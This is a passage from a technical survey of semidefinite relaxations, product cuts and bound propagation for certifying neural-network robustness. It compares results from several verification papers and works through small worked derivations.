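4. Divide this range into equal pieces. Use a linear program to search for an inequality that holds on all the pieces but that the current solution violates.
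5. Add the inequalities found, solve the relaxation again and repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds.

(The paper prints the matrix in step 2 with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, because semidefiniteness leaves that matrix without positive eigenvalues.)

Ma and Sojoudi prove that pieces of equal width minimise the total area between the parabola and its chords. The area over a piece of width w is w³/6, and for a fixed total width the sum of the cubes is smallest when all the widths are equal.

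An inequality can hold on every piece of a split even though the unsplit relaxation allows points that violate it, as in this example (own calculation). Let t range from −1 to 1, let s be its lifted square, and let a third variable r satisfy r ≤ 1 − t and r ≤ 1 + t. Without a split, the chord is s ≤ 1, so the point t = 0, r = 1, s = 1 is feasible. If t is split at 0, the chords and the bounds on r give s ≤ t ≤ 1 − r on the right half and s ≤ −t ≤ 1 − r on the left half. The inequality s + r ≤ 1 holds on both halves and excludes the point.

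The third variable is essential because an inequality in t and s alone that holds on every piece also holds at the two ends of the full range, and therefore on the original chord between them. A split can produce a new cut only in combination with the relaxation's other constraints, so the method needs a linear program to search for one.

That linear program finds a cut whenever one exists for the chosen direction and pieces, and adding cuts never worsens the bound. Ma and Sojoudi also claim that the bound becomes exact as the numbers of rounds and splitting points grow without limit. They assume in their proof that a fine enough split always yields a cut if the lifted square is too large, which is not true in general. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1 without other constraints, a solution with x = 0 and P[x²] = ½ is an average of the exact points at x = −1, 0 and 1, with weights ¼, ½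 and ¼, so it satisfies every valid linear inequality. The proof therefore does not establish convergence (own derivation). Solving the pieces separately avoids the problem, because splitting at 0 forces P[x²] to be 0 when x = 0.

### The Iris experiments

Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower and three species. The excess in the table is the sum of all lifted squares minus the sum of the true squares, and it is zero for an exact solution.

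| Hidden layers | Splitting points | ε | Certified without cuts | Certified with cuts | Excess without cuts | Excess with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 0% | 80% | 31.2 | 27.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.075 | 0% | 60% | 491.7 | 61.1 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.075 | 0% | 100% | 513.7 | 70.1 |

The excess is a poor guide to how much a method certifies. With 10 hidden layers, the cuts reduced the excess by only 13% but raised the certified share from 0% to 80%. Another method, which penalises the excess along the direction of the objective, reduced it further, to 20.4, but left the certified share at 0%.

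The rise from 60% to 100% with more splitting points is weak evidence for the theory, because the two rows must come from different networks or different flowers. Their excesses differ even without cuts, when the relaxation does not use splitting points. The samples were also tiny. The published bounds and running times cover five flowers per network, and every certified share is a multiple of 20%, so the shares probably rest on five flowers too, which would make the difference between 60% and 100% two flowers.

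For the network with 10 hidden layers, the method took between 143 and 166 seconds per flower, and the linear program took about 60% of that time. The program has one condition for each combination of lifted entry and piece, so a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 200 neurons would need about 41 million conditions for a single direction with 20 splitting points (own calculation). Ma and Sojoudi expect that a specialised solver could exploit the program's sparsity, but they did not build one. The experiments show that directional cuts can close a gap that semidefiniteness leaves open in small deep networks, but not that the method would work on images.

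### Requiring the margin to be exact

Two successors to the 2022 verifier appeared in 2023, and both use fixed directions instead of eigenvectors of the current solution. In the first, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, add one constraint to each matrix of the layerwise relaxation:

P[(v·x)²] = (v·x)².

Because the lifted matrix is an average over a set of points, this means v·x has the same value at every point in the set.

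In the last matrix, v·x is the margin without its constant. In the earlier matrices, Lan and colleagues build v from the neurons that are always on, so v·x is a fixed number minus the sum S of those neurons' slacks. S is zero, so v·x is constant and the constraint reduces to the linear equation P[S²] = 0. Together with semidefiniteness, this equation makes the product of S with every variable zero. These zero products are the RLT products of the equation S = 0, and imposing them for each always-on neuron separately could tighten the relaxation further (own derivation).

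Only the constraint on the margin is non-convex. The algorithm replaces it with a sequence of convex problems:

1. Solve the layerwise relaxation. If its bound is positive, stop. Otherwise, use the bound as the first target δ.
2. Among all solutions whose average margin is at least δ, minimise the average squared distance between the margin and δ, plus a penalty for violating the constraints in the earlier matrices. Call the minimum D².
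3. Take the average margin of this solution as the new lower bound, and stop if it is positive.
4. Raise the target to δ + D and repeat from step 2. Stop without a certificate when D is zero.

The new target is safe because it cannot exceed the true minimum margin m. The network evaluation that attains m is one of the solutions in step 2, where it has squared distance (m − δ)² and no penalty. So D is at most m − δ, and δ + D is at most m. The lower bound from step 3 lies between δ and δ + D, so it is also valid (own derivation).

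Lan and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the minimum of the relaxation with the non-linear constraints. That minimum can still be lower than the true one. In the example with y₁ and y₂, the semidefinite optimum is the average of two points, (x₁, x₂; y₁, y₂) = (1, 1; 1.71, 0.71) and (1, −1; 0.71, 1.71). The outputs add up to 2.41 at both points, so the margin is already the same at both. D is zero in the first round, and the bound stays at about 0.09 (own calculation).

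The paper also says that its method always gives a provably tighter solution than the 2022 one, because RLT cuts can be added to it. With those cuts the method is at least as tight, but the claim does not hold for the verifier used in the experiments, which has no such cuts. In the earlier example with y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the margin 5/2 − y − x₁ + x₂, the iterative method stays at about 0.19, while a single RLT cut raises the bound to ¼ (own calculation).

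### One direction per neuron, with branching

In the second paper, written with Benedikt Brückner, Lan and colleagues take one direction from each neuron's ReLU equation. For y = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂), the equation y² − 2(x₁ + x₂)y = 0 is a difference of two squares (own calculation):

(x₁ + x₂ − 2y)² − (x₁ + x₂ + y)² = 0.

The relaxation requires P[(x₁ + x₂ − 2y)²] = P[(x₁ + x₂ + y)²]. Suppose the second lifted square were exact, so that it equalled (x₁ + x₂ + y)². Semidefiniteness makes the first at least as large as the true square, so (x₁ + x₂ − 2y)² ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + y)², which simplifies to y(y − 2x₁ − 2x₂) ≤ 0. Both factors are non-negative, so their product is zero and the neuron's output is correct.

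Lan and colleagues prove this in general: a neuron's quadratic form has at most one negative eigenvalue, and the relaxation is exact if the lifted square is exact along the corresponding eigenvector of every neuron. For a neuron with weights w, this direction is proportional to

t = y + w·x/(√(1 + ‖w‖²) − 1),

a weighted sum of the output and the pre-activation without its constant (own calculation). It depends only on the weights, so the verifier computes it once.

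An exact square is a non-convex requirement, so the verifier uses the chord of t and reduces the error by branching:

1. Compute a range for each t from the bounds of the variables, and solve the layerwise relaxation with all the chords.
2. Choose the subproblem with the lowest bound. If that bound is positive, every other bound is positive too and the network is certified.
3. In this subproblem, find the direction with the largest difference between the lifted square and the true square, multiplied by the size of the eigenvalue.
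4. Split its interval at the midpoint, solve the two new subproblems, discard any that are infeasible and return to step 2.

The bound always lies between the layerwise bound and the true minimum, and Lan and colleagues describe the method as complete in principle. Their theorem proves only that the relaxation is at least as tight as the layerwise one, although they call it tighter even before any branching. If the ranges in step 1 come from the separate bounds of the variables, as the paper's description suggests, the argument with balls applies, so the chords change nothing before the first split and all the improvement comes from branching (own derivation).

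The verifier did little branching in the experiments. On average, it took only 2% to 45% longer per image than the layerwise relaxation. An image needs at most nine semidefinite programs before any split, one for each rival, and each split adds two. If all the programs take equally long, the verifier made at most about two splits per image on average (own calculation). The results therefore give little indication of what the method could achieve with more time.

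### Comparison with the 2022 cuts

Neither 2023 paper includes results for the RLT verifier. All three papers report results on the first 100 images of each test set and largely the same networks, so the next table combines their shares of certified images. The 2022 results are for symbolic pre-activation bounds, except on the two large networks, which have results only for interval bounds. Both 2023 methods used bounds from VeriNet, a verifier that also propagates bounds symbolically. A dash means there is no result.

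| Network | No successful attack | Layerwise, no cuts | RLT cuts (2022) | Iterative (2023) | Branch-and-bound (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 94% | 91% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 6 × 100 | 91% | 75% | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| 9 × 100 | 86% | 35% | 70% | 47% | 47% |
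| 6 × 200 | 96% | 92% | – | 94% | 93% |
| 8 × 1024, ε = 0.1 | 89% | 83% | 82% | 86% | – |
| 8 × 1024, ε = 0.3 | 34% | 28% | 26% | 33% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 20 | 20% | 17% | – | 18% | 18% |

On the 9 × 100 network, the RLT cuts certified 23 more images than either successor. On the 6 × 100 network, they certified 7 more than one successor and 10 more than the other. The layerwise relaxation without cuts certified the same share of images on these networks in the 2022 and 2023 papers, so the methods probably started from similar bounds. The published results therefore favour the RLT cuts wherever the comparison is fair and a difference could show. Nobody has reported results for either successor with the RLT cuts added.

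The successor's lead on the two large networks is weaker evidence, because the two verifiers use different pre-activation bounds. With VeriNet's bounds, the layerwise relaxation without cuts certifies 83% at ε = 0.1, one point more than the 2022 verifier with cuts and interval bounds. Tight bounds therefore give most of the 2022 increase "from 0% to 82%" without the cuts. The baselines on this network remain confusing. The 2023 paper lists 10% for interval arithmetic, where the 2022 paper had 80%. It still lists 0% for the triangle relaxation, which should certify at least as many images as interval arithmetic.

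The row for the 9 × 100 network is also suspicious. Both 2023 papers report 47% certified and an average of 625 seconds per image, although they use different algorithms. For the iterative method, the layerwise relaxation takes 446 seconds and the 2.8 iterations take 167 seconds each, which adds up to about 914 seconds, not 625 (own calculation). One of the two entries may be a copying error.

The 2023 papers also report results for β-CROWN on the same 100 images, a comparison that was missing in 2022. β-CROWN certified 78% on the 6 × 100 network and 69% on the 9 × 100 network. The RLT verifier certified 12 more images on the first network and one more on the second.

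### Where to split

Lan and colleagues split at the midpoint because this minimises the remaining area between chord and parabola, a criterion Ma and Sojoudi also use. But splitting at the midpoint may not exclude the current solution. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1 and the current solution has x = ½ and P[x²] = ½, splitting at 0 gives the chord P[x²] ≤ x on the right half, which the solution satisfies. Splitting at the current value, ½, gives P[x²] ≤ ¼ at x = ½ on both sides, which excludes the solution (own calculation). Sherali and Tuncbilek's algorithm for polynomial problems splits at the current value.

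The midpoint also need not be where the ReLU switches on. For y = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂) with inputs between −1 and 1, t = x₁ + x₂ + y ranges from −2 to 6, and the neuron switches on at t = 0. Splitting at the midpoint, t = 2, leaves the neuron unstable in the lower half. Splitting at t = 0 would fix its state in each piece (own calculation), as β-CROWN's splits do.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, study splits of the input box. (This is a different Anderson from the one behind the hull cuts.) For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that such a split never worsens the semidefinite bound, though a badly chosen one may not improve it. They also show that the total amount by which the lifted squares of the inputs exceed the true squares is at most the sum of ((u − l)/2)² over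 all inputs, where l and u are the endpoints of each input's widest piece. For splits along a single input, this sum is smallest when the pieces are equal.

The limit also suggests why splitting pixels one at a time helps so little. With 784 pixels and the same ε for each, halving one pixel's interval lowers the limit by about 0.1% (own calculation). The limit can't be used to choose which pixel to split, since all the intervals have the same width. Anderson and colleagues derive a separate rule for choosing which input to split.

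More is known about splitting for the triangle relaxation, where a split at z = 0 makes the neuron exact on both sides. Anderson and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of first-layer neurons to split is NP-hard, so they minimise the worst-case error instead. For one hidden layer, this means multiplying the triangle's height at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l), by the weight with which the neuron's output lowers the margin, and splitting the neuron with the largest product. They report that this rule outperforms the leading branching heuristic on small and medium-sized networks with one hidden layer, and that an extension to deep networks performs about as well as that heuristic.

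## Running time, solver failures and scale

The 2022 verifier took three hours to process a single image for the 9 × 100 network. It has to solve several semidefinite programs per image, and every product cut makes these programs larger.

### What the solver's time depends on

Semidefinite verifiers usually call an interior-point solver such as MOSEK, which improves a lifted matrix step by step while keeping all its eigenvalues positive. Each step factorises the matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of rows. Splitting one large matrix into a small one for each pair of layers therefore saves a lot of time.

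Each step also requires solving a system of linear equations, typically with one unknown per constraint. If few of its coefficients are zero, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of constraints and the arithmetic with the cube. In the 9 × 100 network, using 20% of the cuts for the first pair of layers gives 46,800 cuts, and the system takes about 9 gigabytes. With all 235,200 cuts, it would take about 221 gigabytes and 125 times as much arithmetic (own calculation). Deleting stable neurons reduces these figures.

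The solver repeats the whole computation for each rival class. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has 100 classes, so each image requires solving up to 99 programs.

In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Margot Boyer and colleagues added 10% of the RLT cuts to the layerwise relaxation. The average time per image rose from 559 to 3,699 seconds on a 9 × 100 network, and from 906 to 12,184 seconds on a 9 × 200 network.

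### Why the solver fails on deep networks

Interior-point solvers for semidefinite programs rely on strict feasibility, which means that some matrix satisfies all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. If the program and its dual are both strictly feasible, they have the same optimal value, and the solver stops when the gap between its current primal and dual objective values is close to zero. Without strict feasibility, the gap may never close, and rounding errors can lead to wrong answers.

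In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ryota Ueda and colleagues found that the semidefinite programs for deep networks lose strict feasibility, which they call interior-point vanishing. They searched for the feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is positive, the program is strictly feasible. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, and a solver with 512-bit precision instead of the usual 64.

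In a second experiment, they ran an ordinary-precision solver on full-size images and counted the programs it solved. The table combines the two experiments. The last two columns show the more successful of their five remedies.

| Layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue | Original relaxation, solved | Layerwise relaxation, solved | ReLU equations loosened, solved | No bounds on hidden layers, solved |
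|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0, within numerical error | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0, within numerical error | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0, within numerical error | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which concerns neurons that are always off. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the chord forces its lifted square to be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. They delete the neurons they know to be off, but argue that undetected ones still cause the problem. That does not follow from their proof, because an undetected neuron has a positive computed upper bound, so the chord allows its lifted square to be positive (own derivation).

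Small weights, the other possible explanation for the solver failures, are unlikely to be the main cause. A neuron's lifted square cannot exceed that of its pre-activation, so if the neuron's weights and constant are all close to zero, its diagonal entry is too. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue then cannot be much above zero, because it never exceeds the smallest diagonal entry. But rescaling the weights to avoid such neurons hardly helped, and the solver still finished only 8% of the programs at ten layers.

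The zeros in the table may be positive numbers too small to measure. If every neuron is unstable and no output is a linear combination of the inputs, the other outputs and a constant, then averaging the product matrices from enough real network evaluations gives a strictly feasible matrix at any depth (own derivation). When Ueda and colleagues dropped the ReLU equations, the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue could take stayed positive but fell to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 16 layers. Dropping constraints cannot lower this value, so it should be no larger with the equations included. A solver with ordinary precision cannot distinguish a number this small from zero.

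They also tested four networks from earlier research, with one program each, and concluded that all four show the problem. The results support this conclusion for only two of the networks, because the other two have smallest eigenvalues of about 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, both above the average for the two-layer networks in the table. One of the two supported cases is a 9 × 100 network, although Lan and colleagues and Batten and colleagues obtained bounds for a network of that size. MOSEK may explain the difference, because it accepts small violations of the constraints, which is why Ueda and colleagues avoided it. A bound computed with such violations is only approximately valid, so a certificate whose margin is barely positive could be wrong.

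### What the remedies give up

The most successful remedy removes the bounds on all hidden layers, which also removes the chords. Ueda and colleagues found that this barely changed the optimal values in their experiments, and they conclude that the bounds do more harm than good. On wider networks, however, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the relaxation certified few images without the chords.

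The new comparison includes only programs that every method solved. The layerwise relaxation solved 2% of the programs at ten layers and none beyond that, so nearly all the evidence comes from networks with at most eight layers of 20 neurons. It is unknown how much the remedy loses on the deep networks where it is needed.

Removing the bounds would also remove the factors used to build the 2022 cuts. Ueda and colleagues tested no RLT cuts besides the chord. In general, a valid product cut does not exclude the average of real network evaluations, so the program can remain strictly feasible unless the product is zero for every input. In the earlier example with two copies of one neuron, the output × slack cuts made the bound exact by forcing the lifted square of y₁ − y₂ to zero. No matrix that satisfies these cuts has only positive eigenvalues (own derivation), so a cut can make the bound exact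 and also make the program harder to solve.

### One solve for all classes

Boyer and colleagues reduce the number of programs per image to one. They introduce a 0-1 variable βⱼ for each rival class, require the βⱼ to add up to 1, and minimise

r₀ − Σ βⱼrⱼ,

where r₀ is the score of the correct class and rⱼ the score of rival j. The minimum puts the whole weight on the strongest rival, so it equals the smallest margin over all rivals.

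The objective now contains products of class variables and neuron outputs, so the βⱼ join the last two hidden layers in the final matrix of the layerwise relaxation. Because the βⱼ are 0-1 variables and only one of them can be 1, the relaxation can use P[βⱼ²] = βⱼ and P[βᵢβⱼ] = 0. For an output y between 0 and U, the McCormick inequalities become (own derivation)

- P[βⱼy] ≥ 0
- P[βⱼy] ≤ U·βⱼ
- P[βⱼy] ≤ y
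- P[βⱼy] ≥ y − U(1 − βⱼ).

The paper prints βⱼ instead of a U in the last cut. This would force y to be zero whenever βⱼ is zero, so it must be a misprint.

Boyer and colleagues build the same four cuts for the scores, using bounds L and U on each score. They need no new lifted variables, because a score is a weighted sum of outputs.

They add two further inequalities for each pair of rivals. One is the sum of two products, (1 − β₁ − β₂)(r₁ − L₁) ≥ 0 and β₂(U₂ − r₂) ≥ 0. It is redundant: the second product is already among the score cuts, and since 1 − β₁ − β₂ is the sum of the other class variables, the first is a sum of score cuts. The other inequality is

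P[β₂r₂] ≥ r₁ − U₁(1 − β₂).

When β₂ = 1, the inequality requires the chosen rival to score at least as high as rival 1. Some feasible choices violate this, but the best one satisfies it, so the minimum stays the same. The product constraint β₂(r₂ − r₁) ≥ 0 expresses the same requirement and implies the inequality, so imposing the product directly would be at least as tight (own derivation).

### What the combined relaxation loses

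With the same constraints on the network, the combined relaxation never gives a higher bound than the lowest bound from the separate relaxations. This is because the solution that gives the lowest bound, with its class variable set to 1, is a feasible point of the combined relaxation with the same value (own derivation).

The combined bound can also be strictly lower. Let y = max(0, x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let the correct class have a constant score of ¼. Rival 1's score is x − y and rival 2's is −x − 1. (A neuron that is always on can carry x to the last hidden layer.) Neither rival's score exceeds 0, so both margins are at least ¼. The separate relaxations prove this, using y ≥ x for rival 1 and x ≥ −1 for rival 2.

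Now average two cases with equal weight:

- β₁ = 1, x = 1, y = 0
- β₂ = 1, x = −1, y = 0

The ReLU constraints hold on average, although y should be 1 in the first case. Rival 1 scores 1 in the first case and rival 2 scores 0 in the second, so the combined margin is ¼ − ½ = −¼. The cuts between class variables and outputs allow this point. The score cut β₁(U₁ − r₁) ≥ 0 excludes it if U₁ = 0, but not if the verifier uses interval arithmetic, which gives U₁ = 1 (own calculation).

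### Removing neurons that are always on

Boyer and colleagues remove the neurons that are always off. They also remove those that are always on, except in the last hidden layer. An always-on neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so its formula can replace it wherever it appears.

In the layerwise relaxation, this substitution can create products that no matrix contains. For example, if a neuron in layer 2 is always on, replacing it in the ReLU equation of a layer-3 neuron produces products between layers 3 and 1. Boyer and colleagues replace each of these products by its McCormick bounds, which turns the ReLU equation into a pair of weaker inequalities. The paper swaps the lower and upper bounds, which must be another misprint. Choosing a bound for each product separately would give exponentially many inequalities per neuron, but they use only four.

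On the 9 × 100 network, this removal cut computing time by more than half for the relaxation with 10% of the cuts. For the combined relaxation, it cut computing time by more than 60% when there were at least 1.5 times as many always-on neurons as unstable ones. It also reduced the certified share, most for the combined relaxation.

### What the single solve achieved

The table shows how many correctly classified images the combined relaxation and the two layerwise relaxations each certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The combined relaxation used all the RLT cuts on the first and third networks and 60% of them on the second. A dash means there is no certified count, and the time next to it comes from a single image.

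| Network | Combined relaxation | Layerwise with 10% of the cuts | Layerwise, no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896) | 41 of 96 (3,699) | 41 of 96 (559) |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054) | 56 of 100 (12,184) | 56 of 100 (906) |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091) | – (92,776) | – (72,136) |

The 2022 cuts did not change the certification rate on either MNIST network, but they multiplied the running time by 7 on one and 13 on the other. Boyer and colleagues write that the cuts improve the certification rate, but their own table shows no improvement. Lan and colleagues had reported an increase from 35% to 70% on their 9 × 100 network. The two experiments differ in several ways. Boyer and colleagues trained their own networks on adversarial examples, took images from the training set and stopped at 10% of the cuts, whereas the 2022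 verifier went on to 20% for images it had not yet certified. The new result shows that the gain does not carry over to every network of the same size, but it does not refute the earlier result.

On the 9 × 200 network, the combined relaxation certified 15 more images than its competitors. Combining the classes cannot tighten the bound, and removing always-on neurons loosens it, so the gain must come from the additional constraints, most likely the larger share of RLT cuts. On the 9 × 100 network, even the full set of cuts did not make up for the losses.

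The time saved by the combined program depends on the number of classes. With 99 rivals, the layerwise relaxation without cuts took about 730 seconds per rival. The combined program took about three times as long as that but replaced all 99 separate programs, so it was about 35 times as fast overall (own calculation). With nine rivals, it was slower than the layerwise relaxation without cuts on both networks. In another test, on datasets with 5 to 67 classes, the time for separate programs rose steeply with the number of classes, while the time for the combined program stayed about the same.

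Boyer and colleagues compare their method only with other semidefinite relaxations. For CIFAR-100 they give no certified share for any competing method, so their result there is evidence of speed but not of better accuracy.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers use bound propagation rather than semidefinite programming. Bound propagation replaces each ReLU in the margin with a linear lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and then substitutes the formula for its pre-activation. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a box has a simple formula. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. If the minimum is not positive, verifiers such as β-CROWN use branch and bound to split unstable neurons.

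In the earlier example, with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the margin 5/2 − y₁ − y₂, splitting into three cases proves the exact minimum of ½ (own calculation), and each case takes little computation. Without a split, bound propagation gives −½, as does the triangle relaxation. If the first neuron is off, the bound rises to ½. If it is on, the bound stays at −½, but splitting the second neuron as well gives 5/2 − 2x₁ when that neuron is on and 5/2 − x₁ − x₂ when it is off, both of which are at least ½. The semidefinite relaxation gave a bound of only 0.09, and adding the slack × slack cut raised this to 0.19.

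The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers on common problems. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that all the top tools in its recent editions combine bound propagation with branch and bound. They describe the CROWN family, which includes β-CROWN, as particularly successful. NeuralSAT, which adds logical reasoning about ReLU on/off patterns, came second in 2025. Mixed-integer and semidefinite formulations scale only to a few thousand ReLUs. Vidal and Ferry also cite studies in which no algorithm was best on every problem.

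### Semidefinite bounds without a semidefinite solver

Bound propagation works well when each pixel can change independently, but it does much worse when the limit applies to the Euclidean length ρ of the whole change. The allowed inputs then form a ball of radius ρ, which standard bound propagation encloses in a box. For n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is a factor of 28 for an MNIST image.

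SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the ball directly. Suppose the verifier needs a linear lower bound g·x + h for the weighted outputs c·max(0, x), where x lies within a distance ρ of a centre x̂. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes g from ordinary bound propagation and improves only the constant h:

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ), with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive this formula from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, but one can also check it by hand. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to c·max(0, x) − g·x never raises the value. The sum then splits into a separate problem for each coordinate, and coordinate i contributes a minimum of −φᵢ²/(2λ) (own derivation). Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve λ by gradient steps. It needs only one λ per layer, whereas a semidefinite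 program needs a matrix.

For example, −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) has a minimum of −√2, or about −1.41, on the disc of radius 1 around zero. Bound propagation uses the linear lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, which has a minimum of −1.71 over the disc. SDP-CROWN raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, which makes the bound exact (own calculation).

The largest network in the 2025 SDP-CROWN experiments had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. But SDP-CROWN needs a tight enclosing shape in every layer. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. This second ellipsoid can be far too large unless training has kept the network's Lipschitz constant small. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted ellipsoid and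 also optimises the slopes.

The next table gives the share of problems certified in their experiments. BICCOS is a version of β-CROWN with additional cuts. The verifiers that use branch and bound were limited to 150 seconds per problem.

| Network and radius | No successful attack | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Tilted shapes (2026) | Tilted shapes with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
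| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 50.5% | 39% | 40.5% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The first two networks were trained to limit their Lipschitz constants, and the last two were not. The new method's lead over the best earlier verifier is largest on the small convolutional MNIST network, one of the last two.

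For the first network, the 2025 paper also reports a method that solves a full semidefinite relaxation through a nonconvex factorisation. It certified 53% of the images, but the stronger attack in the 2026 paper failed on only 50.5%. The 2026 paper uses the same network and settings, and several of its other results match the 2025 paper's exactly. If the images are also the same, at least five of the 200 images were wrongly certified (own calculation). A solver that has not quite converged could produce such errors, whereas SDP-CROWN's bounds are valid for every positive λ, apart from rounding errors.

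### Whether product cuts can enter bound propagation

GCP-CROWN (2022) and BICCOS (2024) add general cutting planes to β-CROWN. The cuts come from a mixed-integer solver or from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out, and they can link several neurons. Each cut has the form g·v ≤ b, where v contains the network's variables, and gets a multiplier μ ≥ 0. Adding μ(g·v − b) to the margin never raises it at a valid point, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. Ordinary bound propagation can compute this bound.

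RLT cuts can enter in this way once their lifted variables have been eliminated. In the earlier example with y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, x − ½) and the margin 5/8 − y₁ + 2y₂, products with an on/off variable gave the cut y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½. Adding this cut with multiplier 1 gives the lower bound ⅛ + y₂ on the margin. Since y₂ ≥ 0, the margin is at least ⅛, which is its exact minimum (own calculation).

A cut that still contains P[x₁y₂] is harder to include in bound propagation, which has no such variable. But a multiplier can be applied to the product itself instead of its linearised form. For example, suppose a network has two copies of one neuron and the margin is y₂ − y₁ + ¼. Because both copies have the same pre-activation, DeepSDP's pairwise inequality, which combines their output × slack products, reduces to (y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 0. Adding μ(y₁ − y₂)² to the margin gives a lower bound of ¼ − (y₁ −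 y₂) + μ(y₁ − y₂)², which is never below ¼ − 1/(4μ). With μ = 2, the margin is at least ⅛, so the network is certified without a semidefinite solver (own derivation).

In larger networks, the multipliers must keep the quadratic part positive semidefinite, and checking this takes a lot of computation. Chiu and colleagues face the same problem in their 2026 method, which is derived by attaching multipliers to constraints on a lifted matrix. They use a stricter but simpler test, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The test is applied after a rescaling that the verifier also optimises. The certificate for the two copies passes because its matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Product cuts could be added to the 2026 method through the same matrix, but each product of two different neurons adds off-diagonal entries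 that the diagonal entries must offset (own derivation).

The 2026 method does not include products of two neurons' outputs or slacks. Chiu and colleagues also extend their formula to pixel-wise perturbations, the kind the RLT verifiers handle, but all their experiments use Euclidean perturbations.
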